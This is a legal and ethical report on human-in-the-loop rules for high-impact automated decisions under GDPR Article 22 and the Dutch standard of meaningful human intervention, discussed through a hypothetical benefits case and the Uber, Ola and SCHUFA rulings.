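# Human Intervention in High-Impact Automated Decisions, and the Dutch Standard of Meaningful Human Intervention

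## What is a human-in-the-loop requirement?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal rule that requires a person to take part in a decision that a computer could otherwise make alone. Lawmakers apply such rules mostly to important decisions, such as whether a household receives a benefit, a bank lends money, or an employer invites an applicant to an interview. Software may calculate, sort, score or advise, but a person must make the decision or at least be available to reconsider it. The main European rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018.

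Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, use "human in the loop" in its legal sense, for an arrangement in which a person keeps final authority over what the system produces. Engineers also use the phrase when people help to train or test an algorithm. Governments have come to favor the legal arrangement. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, 23 of them passed or proposed legislation. Green defines human oversight as judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a prediction or decision about a particular case, which excludes the work of a task force that examines a system in general.

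### Automation and decision support

Under full automation, software turns data into an outcome that takes effect without anyone looking at the case. In decision support, the software gives a score, flag, draft or recommendation to a person, who then decides. Many of the best-known government systems are decision support, at least formally. Green's examples include judges who see a risk score before they rule on pretrial release, and child protection workers who consult a predictive model when they choose which families to investigate. Because an official may approve whatever the software produces, courts and regulators have had to work out when a decision signed by a person still counts as automated.

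Automated systems also differ in how they reach their output. Some apply a fixed rule that a person wrote in advance, such as refusing any applicant whose savings exceed the legal limit. An outsider can read that rule and compare it with the statute. Other systems use a model learned from data. Developers supply past cases with known outcomes, and the software finds which combinations of characteristics went with which outcome, then applies that pattern to new cases. The pattern may consist of hundreds of numerical weights that mean little to a reader. A municipal policy in the Gemeenteblad (2025), the official gazette of Dutch municipalities, uses "algorithm" only for systems with clear decision rules and contrasts them with AI, which can be self-learning and harder to follow. Most writers on the subject use "algorithm" for both.

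Both fixed-rule software and learned models can fully automate a decision or support a person who makes it. A cash machine, for example, follows a fixed rule when it automatically refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty. A learned model is decision support when it gives a score to an official, who then decides.

### Profiling and risk selection

Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate, analyse or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), an early legal analysis of the European rule, divides profiling into two steps. First, an organisation searches data for patterns and derives a set of assumptions, called the profile. Then it treats people according to that profile. These people need not be the ones whose data produced it.

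Public bodies often use profiling for risk selection. A tax office or benefits agency receives more returns and applications than its staff can examine closely, so it uses software to choose which ones officials will check. In principle, this selection doesn't decide the outcome of a case, but a model may still send one group of people to the fraud department far more often than another. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP, 2024), therefore advised that public bodies must investigate and address the risk of discrimination before they start, and reassess it periodically.

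In a hypothetical case, a Dutch municipality has trained a model on its earlier fraud investigations. The model gives every new application for social assistance, the benefit of last resort, a score between 0 and 100, and any application that scores above 70 is flagged. Ms Jansen, a cleaner with irregular hours who has moved house three times in two years, applies and scores 82. Mr Smit, an official in the benefits department, receives the flag and her file. He can grant or refuse the benefit, ask Jansen for bank statements, or arrange a home visit.

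The model has profiled Jansen, and the municipality has used the profile for risk selection. Whether the municipality has also taken a solely automated decision depends on what happens between the flag and Jansen's letter. It clearly has if the software itself refuses every application above 70, but not if Smit studies the file and reaches a conclusion that could have gone the other way.

### Article 22, part by part

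The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data. In the invented case, the controller is the municipality. Article 22 has four paragraphs.

The first paragraph contains the ban. It gives everyone a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. As Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the European data protection authorities, read this in its 2017 guidelines as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. The word "right" could also mean that the affected person has to invoke it. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, most legal writers and the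 district courts of The Hague and Amsterdam read it as a prohibition, though the legal scholar Luca Tosoni has examined the case for treating it as a right to object. A right to object would not help someone who never learns that a computer made the decision.

Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the phrase "including profiling" refers to one form of the processing that the ban covers, not a condition for the ban to apply. A system that refuses benefits by applying a simple fixed rule, without human involvement, therefore falls under Article 22 just as one using a learned model does. A profile that only supports a human decision, or that has no serious effect on anyone, falls outside the ban.

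A decision meets the threshold if it has a legal effect or a similarly significant one. A legal effect changes someone's rights or duties, as the refusal of a social benefit does. A similarly significant effect is less clearly defined, but the GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Bygrave, writing about similar wording in an older directive, doubted that only financial effects count. He argued that a decision can be significant even when it changes nothing, for instance when no applicant gets the job after a psychometric test. An adverse effect can also be too trivial to meet the threshold. Refusing Jansen's application clearly meets it, asking for one more bank statement probably does not, and a home visit by fraud investigators is somewhere in between.

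In this report, a "high-impact" decision is any decision that reaches the threshold in Article 22 of the GDPR, whether a person or a computer makes it. The GDPR does not use the term. Green uses it for decisions that require "meaningful human review" under a Washington State law on facial recognition.

The second paragraph lifts the ban in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
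- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The second exception is the relevant one for a benefits office, because Jansen has no contract with the municipality and consent means little when the alternative is having no income. The Dutch legislature has used this exception in Article 40 of the UAVG, the act that implements the GDPR in the Netherlands.

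The third paragraph of Article 22 sets out safeguards for decisions based on a contract or consent. The controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million, in part because, according to Lazcoz and de Hert, it had not put these rights in place for riders managed by its algorithms. For decisions authorised by law, the GDPR requires only "suitable measures", without a minimum list, and member states differ in the safeguards they provide. The right to human intervention, probably the best-known part of Article 22, therefore does not automatically apply under the exception that public bodies mostly rely on.

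The last paragraph restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Even a decision that fits one of the exceptions may rest on such data only if suitable safeguards are in place and either the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The article has been compared to Swiss cheese because it contains a ban, exceptions to the ban, and exceptions to those exceptions.

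### Two points at which a person can enter

A person can intervene before the decision takes effect. If Smit really judges Jansen's application before the municipality grants or refuses it, the decision is not based solely on automated processing, so the ban does not apply and the municipality does not need an exception.

In a second arrangement, the software's decision takes effect and a human reviews it only if the affected person asks. This is the human intervention of Article 22(3), which presupposes that the automated decision was lawful. Lazcoz and de Hert call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human out of the loop". They illustrate both with examples from the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, in which only a human may reject an application for social security benefits, but an AI system may reject a credit card application if human review is possible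 later. The White Paper also lists real-time supervision with a stop button and limits that designers build into a system, but it illustrates these with driverless cars.

The difference is large for someone in Jansen's position. Prior review covers every applicant without their having to ask, whereas review on request reaches only those who know they can ask and have the energy to do so, and their rent falls due in the meantime. But Lazcoz and de Hert observe that, even with prior review, the human in the loop may be invisible to the affected person, because the GDPR gives individuals no right to learn who that human was or to contact them.

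A municipality can also let an automated decision take effect before the human review without noticing. Suppose its software freezes payment on every flagged application until an official has time to read it, and Smit has a six-week backlog. Even if Smit then reviews the file carefully, Jansen has already gone six weeks without money because of a score.

Dutch lawyers and officials call the first arrangement, when the review is genuine, *betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst*. The government's English-language site translates this as "meaningful human intervention" in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025); "valuable human intervention" means the same thing. The term describes a person with the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome, who judges the case before it has serious consequences. Much of that definition comes from the word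 "meaningful", which Article 22 itself does not contain. In its 2024 advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied the term to risk selection: a public body may select cases automatically without a specific law allowing it, provided that a person then assesses them in this way. The idea also applies outside government. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced guidance on the subject, used loan and job applications as its examples.

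### From the French act of 1978 to the GDPR

France adopted the rule in *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978), on data processing, files and individual liberties. Section 2 barred courts from basing a decision that appraised human conduct on any automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Government bodies and private parties could use such processing as an aid to these decisions, but not as the sole basis. Section 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the data and logic behind automated results used against them.

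Bygrave counts fewer than a handful of countries that followed before 1995, among them Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992. The European Commission then took up the idea in its drafts for a data protection directive. In its 1992 commentary, the Commission accepted that a bank might grant loans purely on a computer's score, but suggested that after a negative score the bank could delay its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

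Article 15 of the 1995 directive required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or significant effects and were based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Member states could let individuals choose whether to exercise the right, as Norway did, or prohibit such decisions outright, as Belgium did. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it depended on so many conditions at once. One condition was that the processing had to evaluate personal aspects. It was unclear, for example, whether this covered an automatic decision on a retirement pension based only on income and assets, though Bygrave thought there were solid grounds for including it. Authorities and courts rarely enforced the article.

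The GDPR removed that doubt by dropping the condition about personal aspects. It also loosened the rule by adding explicit consent as an exception, and it named human intervention among the minimum safeguards. The directive had mentioned only arrangements that let people express their point of view.

Police and prosecutors are covered by a separate law from the same year, the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs the use of personal data in preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Only EU or national law can authorise exceptions, so a contract or the person's consent is not enough. The authorising law must provide at least the right to obtain human intervention, whereas the GDPR does not specify which safeguards such a law must include.

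Article 22 may soon change slightly. The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which would have altered the article's structure. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states appeared to have dropped that change. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) compromise text, kept the right and would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. This would matter more to banks and insurers than to benefits offices. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the other EU institutions come next. Until those talks produce a law, the 2016 wording of Article 22 remains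 in force.

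## Why should a person answer for a high-impact decision?

Article 22 does not explain why a person should take part in a decision. Lazcoz and de Hert found little about the reasons in the GDPR's preparatory documents, but more in those for the 1995 directive. In 1990 the European Commission feared that people would lose their influence over powerful institutions that judged them only by their "data shadow". Two years later it warned that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to sophisticated software and so give up responsibility.

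Supporters of human involvement rely on four main arguments: individual justice, dignity, responsibility and legitimacy. Some of these arguments require a person to look at the case, while others require only that a person answer for the result. That person could be an alderman (a member of the municipal executive) who knows nothing about Ms Jansen's case.

### Individual justice

Reuben Binns (2020), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, argues that justice can require judging a case on its own merits, and that this takes human judgment. His argument has roughly three premises. A just decision takes account of every morally relevant fact in the case. A rule or a statistical model can use only the kinds of facts its makers chose in advance. A person can notice a fact nobody foresaw and work out whether it matters.

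The model that scored Jansen, for example, has data on her three moves but none on the reasons for them. Suppose she moved because each landlord gave her only a temporary contract. The municipality could add a field for temporary contracts, but the next applicant may have moved to look after a parent, and the list of fields will never be complete. Mr Smit can ask each applicant why they moved. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) similarly objects that predictive algorithms in court draw their authority from patterns in a population, whereas the law has traditionally relied on a careful evaluation of the individual.

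The premise about what a person can notice is the most doubtful one, because people generalise too. Smit may have concluded years ago that applicants who move often are hiding a partner. He has an advantage over the model only if he drops that idea when Jansen shows him her contracts. Discretion also means that two officials may treat the same facts differently, and one of them may have favourites. The argument is therefore strong where the law leaves something to judge, such as whether an applicant deserves an exception, and weak where the outcome depends on a fact such as a date of birth.

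Binns also doubts that review on request can deliver individual justice, partly because some applicants are better placed to ask for it. Another reason, as Lazcoz and de Hert report, is that nobody challenges a benefit they received by mistake, so reviewers see only one kind of error.

### Dignity

According to the dignity argument, it is wrong to treat a person only as a data point, even if the outcome is correct. Lazcoz and de Hert connect this idea with the Commission's remark about data shadows, and say the aim is to let people keep the main role in "constituting" themselves. On this view, Jansen should be able to tell the municipality who she is before it decides about her.

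Legal writers often illustrate the point with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which an unreasoning authority arrests Joseph K. on his thirtieth birthday. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove used the novel to describe how databases make bureaucracy more dehumanising. The novel is an awkward example for anyone who wants a human in the loop, because the guards, lawyers and judges who torment K. are all people, and his extensive contact with them gives him no influence.

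The dignity argument therefore seems to depend on whether the applicant can influence the decision, rather than on whether a human is present. If software granted Jansen's application within a minute, few people would say that the municipality had insulted her, even though no official had looked at the file. An official who refused it without reading her letter, however, would be treating her as a data point. Dignity supports a hearing before someone who can act on what she says, at least when the decision may go against her, but it gives little reason to stop software from doing the arithmetic.

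### The responsibility gap

People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control it. The operator is responsible if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning systems make it hard to assign responsibility this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his argument: the less people can directly control or intervene in what a complex technology does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Matthias called the result a "responsibility gap".

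In the benefit case, the developers did not write the pattern that gave Jansen a score of 82, and Smit cannot see that pattern. If the municipality wrongly refuses Jansen's application because of the score, the developers and Smit each have an excuse.

The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. The first claim is plausible for benefits decisions. Nobody could have predicted Jansen's exact score, but anyone who thought about it could have predicted that a model trained on earlier investigations would repeat the municipality's earlier choices about whom to investigate. The managers who bought the model without asking about this risked other people's income, and we blame people for taking such risks.

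*Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'* (Eggert, 2024), a critique of the debate on autonomous weapons, also gives some support to the second claim by separating punishment from compensation. Punishment requires a morally responsible person, but compensation does not, since a state can pay reparations for an injustice whose perpetrators have died. The municipality can likewise pay Jansen what it owes her without first finding a culprit.

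Even where we want a responsible person, that person need not be present when the system acts. In a 2025 article on military systems, Wood argues that limits set beforehand can keep it clear who is responsible when nobody supervises the system as it selects a target. Similarly, a benefits office could decide which applications its software may handle and name the manager who made that choice. On its own, the responsibility argument supports careful human choices about the system, but not necessarily human involvement in every case.

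### Legitimacy

A municipality that refuses social assistance exercises public power over someone who cannot turn to another provider. Such power is legitimate only if the law has given it to someone whom courts, elected representatives and citizens can hold to account. Software cannot hold an office, appear before a council or resign. An accountable official must therefore exercise the power rather than quietly pass it to the software.

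Oswald (2018) notes that existing English rules on the state's discretionary power concern human decisions, and considers these rules a promising way to regulate algorithm-assisted ones. One rule forbids officials with discretion from applying a policy so rigidly that they never consider exceptions, so an official who always followed an algorithm's score would seem to break it.

But a legislature can also decide to allow no discretion. If parliament passes a fixed rule and software applies it exactly, the outcome arguably has more democratic legitimacy than Smit's personal opinion. I think most lawyers would agree that this objection succeeds for a rule that anyone can compare with the statute.

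 It is weaker for a learned model, because no legislator voted on the hundreds of weights that produced Jansen's score.

Accountability in the GDPR falls mainly on organisations. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following the data protection principles and requires it to demonstrate that it does so. Lazcoz and de Hert therefore see human intervention less as an individual right than as a way for organisations to keep control of their own decisions. On this view, the municipality has to show that Smit's work helps to make the decisions lawful, fair and accurate, and his signature alone is not enough to show this.

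### Tracking and tracing

All four arguments depend on a person being able to control a decision in which software plays a large part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define that control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Campaigners and diplomats had demanded "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without a detailed theory of what it meant. The two philosophers apply their theory to weapons and self-driving cars, but write that it holds equally for automated decisions based on machine learning.

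John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to go outside, so the process that keeps them inside does not respond to reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method, so the process is their own and they are responsible for the result.

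Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two conditions into requirements for people and machines together. Under the tracking condition, a decision-making system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". They explain this with an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. For a fraud check on Jansen, this gives two tests:

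- if she were not hiding income, the process would not treat her as though she were;
- if she were hiding income, the process would detect it.

A process can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and then fail in other cases. In one well-known example, an image classifier separated wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on its photographs but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Jansen's model may be relying on house moves in the same way. Suppose her score would fall from 82 to 55 if she had stayed at one address and everything else were the same. Her score would then depend heavily on her address history and hardly at all on her income.

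That doesn't settle whether the whole process fails, because Smit is part of it. If he asks for bank statements and grants the benefit when they are in order, the process may still track the right facts for Jansen. It may miss an applicant who hides income but never moves house. Under the theory, a process can be imperfectly reliable, and people must decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

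It also leaves open whose reasons count, and these may be the reasons of legislators or designers rather than those of the person handling the case. A municipality that deliberately used its model to discourage poor applicants could have the system under control in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control alone does not make a system good.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The usual comparison is with a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they chose to drink beforehand.

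Suppose the municipality's data analyst knows that the model learned from biased investigations but assumes Smit corrects for this. Smit knows he is responsible for the decision but thinks a score of 82 means an 82% chance of fraud. Neither meets the condition. The municipality could fix this by teaching Smit what the score means, but not by adding a second signature from someone equally misinformed.

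Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a duty to check the system before relying on it. A pilot should find out in advance whether the cockpit will allow a safe response in an emergency, and the designers should make such a check possible. For Smit, this would mean finding out, before he handles his first flag, whether he can see the relevant data and depart from the score.

The theory does not require the person who meets the tracing condition to look at each case. One well-informed manager could be enough for thousands of decisions. That may satisfy the responsibility argument, but Jansen would have no hearing and no one reviewing her case who might notice her temporary contracts.

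### The moral crumple zone

Putting a person in charge can also be unfair to that person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators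 made mistakes, but the newspapers paid much less attention to the designers of the control room and to managers who had ignored a recurring fault with the filters.

Smit could easily end up in the same position. He might receive forty flags a day, each with a score but no explanation, and his manager might ask questions whenever he rejects one. If a newspaper then discovered the wrongful refusals, the alderman could say that a human official took every decision. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for this sort of reassuring talk about humans in the loop.

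The objection is serious when the reviewer is nominal, but it gives no reason to remove a reviewer who has real control. Elish describes a mismatch between blame and control, which an organisation can correct by giving the operator more control or by blaming the people who had it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree, since they consider it unfair to hold people responsible when they lacked the necessary knowledge and opportunity. They add that claims holding such people responsible may also fail in court. The correction costs money, however, because a reviewer may have to handle ten flags a day instead of forty.

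### Are people any better?

Human officials can be prejudiced, tired, inconsistent or wrong, and some people argue that machines should decide instead. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi (2024) accept that people often decide badly, but reply that automation can change the question being decided. Software gives more weight to what an organisation can count, so a judgment about whether someone needs help may turn into a calculation about addresses and payment dates. Making that calculation more accurate may not help to establish whether the person needs help.

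Their reply only partly supports human review, because Solove and Matsumi also doubt that people and machines work well together. Experiments in which reviewers miss an algorithm's errors support that doubt. Poor human judgment is thus a strong objection to the claim that a reviewer will improve accuracy, but a weaker one to the arguments from dignity and legitimacy, which would still apply if the software made fewer mistakes than Smit.

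Human reasoning is also opaque. Smit may not know why he distrusted one applicant and believed another, and he may have thought of the reasons he writes down only after deciding. It can therefore seem unfair to require a model to be more transparent than an official.

Accountability has never depended on knowing what an official was thinking. Smit commits himself to reasons that Jansen and a court can compare with the file and the law. If he writes that she failed to hand in her bank statements, and she has a receipt for them, the decision is open to challenge whatever he was thinking. A court could test reasons generated by software in the same way, so this doesn't prove that only people can justify decisions. But Smit can also answer further questions, admit a mistake and face consequences for it.

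### Eggert's three problems

According to Eggert, supporters of human control over autonomous weapons expect it to make the weapons comply with the law, protect human dignity, and ensure that someone is responsible for wrongful harm. She argues that control does less to solve each of these three problems than people assume. Wilson and colleagues recognise the same problems in civilian fields such as healthcare and finance.

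On compliance, she observes that the laws of war permit some morally wrong killings, so a person who enforces those laws perfectly may still allow a wrong. Smit may likewise allow a wrong by applying a harsh benefits law with great care. Human control can't replace a decent rule, though it may bring an official into contact with the people a bad rule hurts.

On dignity, Eggert notes that people can be extremely cruel. A sadist may fully understand the value of a life and enjoy taking it. She suggests that we may really care about the capacity for responses such as guilt and regret, which machines lack. An official who has that capacity may never use it, so requiring a person's involvement cannot guarantee respect.

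Her treatment of responsibility is more constructive. If a person can and should stop a system from causing harm, failing to do so is a wrongful omission. Suppose Jansen's bank statements are in the file and Smit signs the refusal without opening them. Smit is responsible for failing to prevent a wrong that he could have prevented. If he had two minutes per case and no access to the statements, he could not have prevented it, and whoever arranged his work that way is responsible instead.

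This leads Eggert to a dilemma. People want autonomous weapons partly for their superhuman speed, but a weapon that waits for human judgment loses that advantage. Demanding real-time human control may therefore amount to demanding a ban. The dilemma is milder for benefits, where nobody needs a split-second decision, although genuine review takes some of the staff time that automation was supposed to save. Article 22 already imposes, with exceptions, the kind of ban that Eggert's argument leads to for weapons.

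### What the responsible person needs

Together, these arguments imply that the person's job is fairly demanding. The person must have the power to change the outcome, or neither an unforeseen fact nor anything Jansen says can affect it. They must understand the system well enough to know when to doubt it, and the law and the file well enough to decide without it. They must also be accountable, meaning that others can question them about the decision and they know this when they make it.

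Spreading these qualities over several people is not enough. Suppose the head of department can overrule a score, the data analyst knows what it means, and Smit signs the letters. If Jansen phones to ask why she has no income this month, she will reach Smit, who can neither explain the decision nor change it.

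## When is a decision automated even though a person signed it?

European regulators and courts have rejected the argument that a signature alone takes a decision outside Article 22, which bans only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. On that literal reading, if Ms Jansen complained that a computer refused her benefit, the municipality could simply point to Mr Smit's signature, and any organisation could avoid the ban by paying someone to click "approve" on every decision. Regulators and courts have not always rejected this reading for the same reason. Some ask whether the person who signed had a real part in the decision, while others ask whether the software's output had settled the matter before anyone signed.

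### More than a token gesture

To judge whether a decision was automated, the Article 29 Working Party looked at the person who signed it. The Working Party revised its guidelines on automated decisions in February 2018 (WP251rev.01). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party three months later, endorsed them. The guidelines do not bind courts, but most later discussion starts from them.

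According to the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having an employee routinely apply automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. Before using a system, the organisation makes a written study of the system's risks to people, called a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The DPIA should record how far people are involved in the decisions, and at what stage.

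Smit would meet this standard if he knew the law on social assistance, read Jansen's file as well as her score, and could grant the benefit without his manager's permission. He would fail it if his screen showed only her name, her score of 82, and buttons to grant or refuse the benefit.

The guidelines are less clear about an official who could change the outcome but never does. Suppose an official studies two hundred flagged files and agrees with the model every time. He has the authority to disagree, but someone who looked only at the results would see no influence. The guidelines are probably best read as requiring him to be able and willing to decide differently when the file calls for it, which is hard to prove from a record of two hundred agreements.

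In another example from the guidelines, a system in effect makes a recommendation, and a person reviews it and considers other factors before deciding. That decision is not solely automated. The words "other factors" suggest that the person has to add something to the output. Smit can do this by asking why Jansen moved house. He has less to add when software refuses an applicant whose savings exceed the legal limit, though he can still check whether the savings belong to the applicant.

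### Two courts and one risk team

The Amsterdam courts applied these ideas to a company that had reviewers. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, supported by a British union, wanted to know how the companies had used software to assess them. The GDPR entitled them to more information if the decisions were solely automated. Some of the Uber drivers had lost their accounts because the company suspected them of fraud.

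Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only produced signals of possible fraud, that specialised employees in a risk team then investigated, and that it permanently closed a driver's account only if at least two of them agreed. In March 2021 the court accepted this explanation, which it thought the drivers had not sufficiently refuted, and found that the closures were not solely automated decisions. Uber's software also blocked drivers temporarily as soon as it detected a signal, before any employee had reviewed it. The court did not consider the effect of such a short block serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

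Ola's software could declare a ride invalid and deduct money from the driver's earnings without an employee first assessing the deduction. The district court held that this was a solely automated decision.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that its risk team's involvement amounted to much more than a purely symbolic act. The employees worked in Kraków, and there was no sign that they had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. Uber had also not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court also found that several other processes at the two companies, including allocating rides and calculating drivers' fraud scores, were automated decisions with significant effects.

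The two courts disagreed mainly about proof. The district court accepted a description of Uber's procedure, under which two people had to agree. The court of appeal wanted to know what those people had actually done and whether they were capable of it. Its approach seems better, because Uber can produce the case notes, while a driver in London cannot find out what happened in an office in Kraków.

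Uber lost because it failed to substantiate its claim, so the court did not have to say what review would have been sufficient. The ruling therefore does not establish that a remote team can never review a case properly, or that a reviewer must always telephone the person concerned. But a municipality that relied on Smit's signature, or on two signatures, would risk losing for the same reason.

### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

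Eight months later, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reached a similar result in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) without examining the role of a human reviewer. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells information on people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to calculate the probability that the person will, for instance, repay a loan.

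A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only informed its clients and that they made the actual decisions.

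OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden after the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. The judges saw a gap in the law. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

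The CJEU held that Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The first condition requires a "decision", which the GDPR does not define. The Court read the word broadly because the article covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts that change their legal position, and the preamble says a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the result of a creditworthiness calculation can be a decision.

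The second condition took the Court only a paragraph. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden already described it as automated.

The Court considered the lender's role only under the third condition. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The bank therefore "draws strongly" on the score, and the score itself significantly affects the applicant. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, noted that the difficult point was whether the score counted as a decision, and that the Court settled it by relying on this account of how lenders act.

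With this reasoning, the Court did not have to ask whether the bank's employee had really considered OQ's application. The judgment contains no finding about that employee's authority or the documents they had. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff are involved but follow the score for almost all credit decisions. That fairly describes the practical result, but legally the Court treated SCHUFA's production of the score as the automated decision, rather than the bank's refusal.

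The CJEU's main reason was to prevent a gap in protection. If a score counted only as preparation, a company could calculate it, leave the formal refusal to someone else, and avoid Article 22. OQ would then be unable to get an explanation from anyone. In 2025, the Court addressed what such an explanation must contain in a judgment on another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet.

The Court also described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person does not invoke it. This nearly settles the debate about whether the article's word "right" means only a right to object. Article 22 does not specify the safeguards that national laws authorising automated decisions must contain, but the Court, relying on the preamble, held that they must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. If Dutch law allowed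 the municipality to refuse Jansen automatically, that law would therefore have to let her ask for human intervention afterwards.

### How much reliance is too much?

The Court said that the bank "draws strongly" on the score, that the score plays a "determining role", and that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". These descriptions are not equivalent. For example, a doctor may draw strongly on a blood test that does not determine the diagnosis. The Court did not need to choose between them because all three were true on the facts from Wiesbaden.

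If a hypothetical bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below its threshold, it is in the same position as the lenders in the judgment. If a hypothetical municipality flags 100 applications and its officials grant 70 of them after reading the files, the flag has clearly not determined the outcome. The Court gave no figure for the cases in between, so a municipality that refused 60 or 80 of the 100 could not tell from the judgment whether the flag had determined the outcome.

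Agreement between a score and a decision shows reliance only if the decision would have been different without the score. The 97 applicants may all have had large unpaid debts that any competent lender would have noticed without a score. A bank could test for reliance by asking staff to decide a sample of applications before seeing the scores and again afterwards, then comparing the two sets of decisions. The judgment does not require such a test, but it is hard to see how else an organisation with a high rate of agreement could defend itself.

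Article 22 also protects one person against one decision, whereas "almost all cases" describes what banks usually do. An applicant may therefore have been subject to an automated decision even if a bank employee read her file carefully, because the score normally determines the outcome. Conversely, suppose Smit refuses Jansen without opening her file, while his colleagues review flags properly and grant most of the applications. The office as a whole does not draw strongly on the score, so Jansen's protection would have to come from the guidelines and the Amsterdam appeal ruling, under which Smit's refusal was a token gesture.

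The two approaches therefore need different evidence, and a careful organisation would collect both kinds. To show that a review was genuine, it needs records of the reviewer's training and of what the reviewer saw and did. To show that a score was not itself the decision, it needs to know how often the outcome follows the score and why.

The legal status of SCHUFA's scores depends on how other companies use them. If one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score and another carefully studies each application, the same score could be an automated decision at the first bank and ordinary information at the second. This is awkward for SCHUFA, which can ask its clients about their practice or restrict it by contract but does not observe their credit decisions directly.

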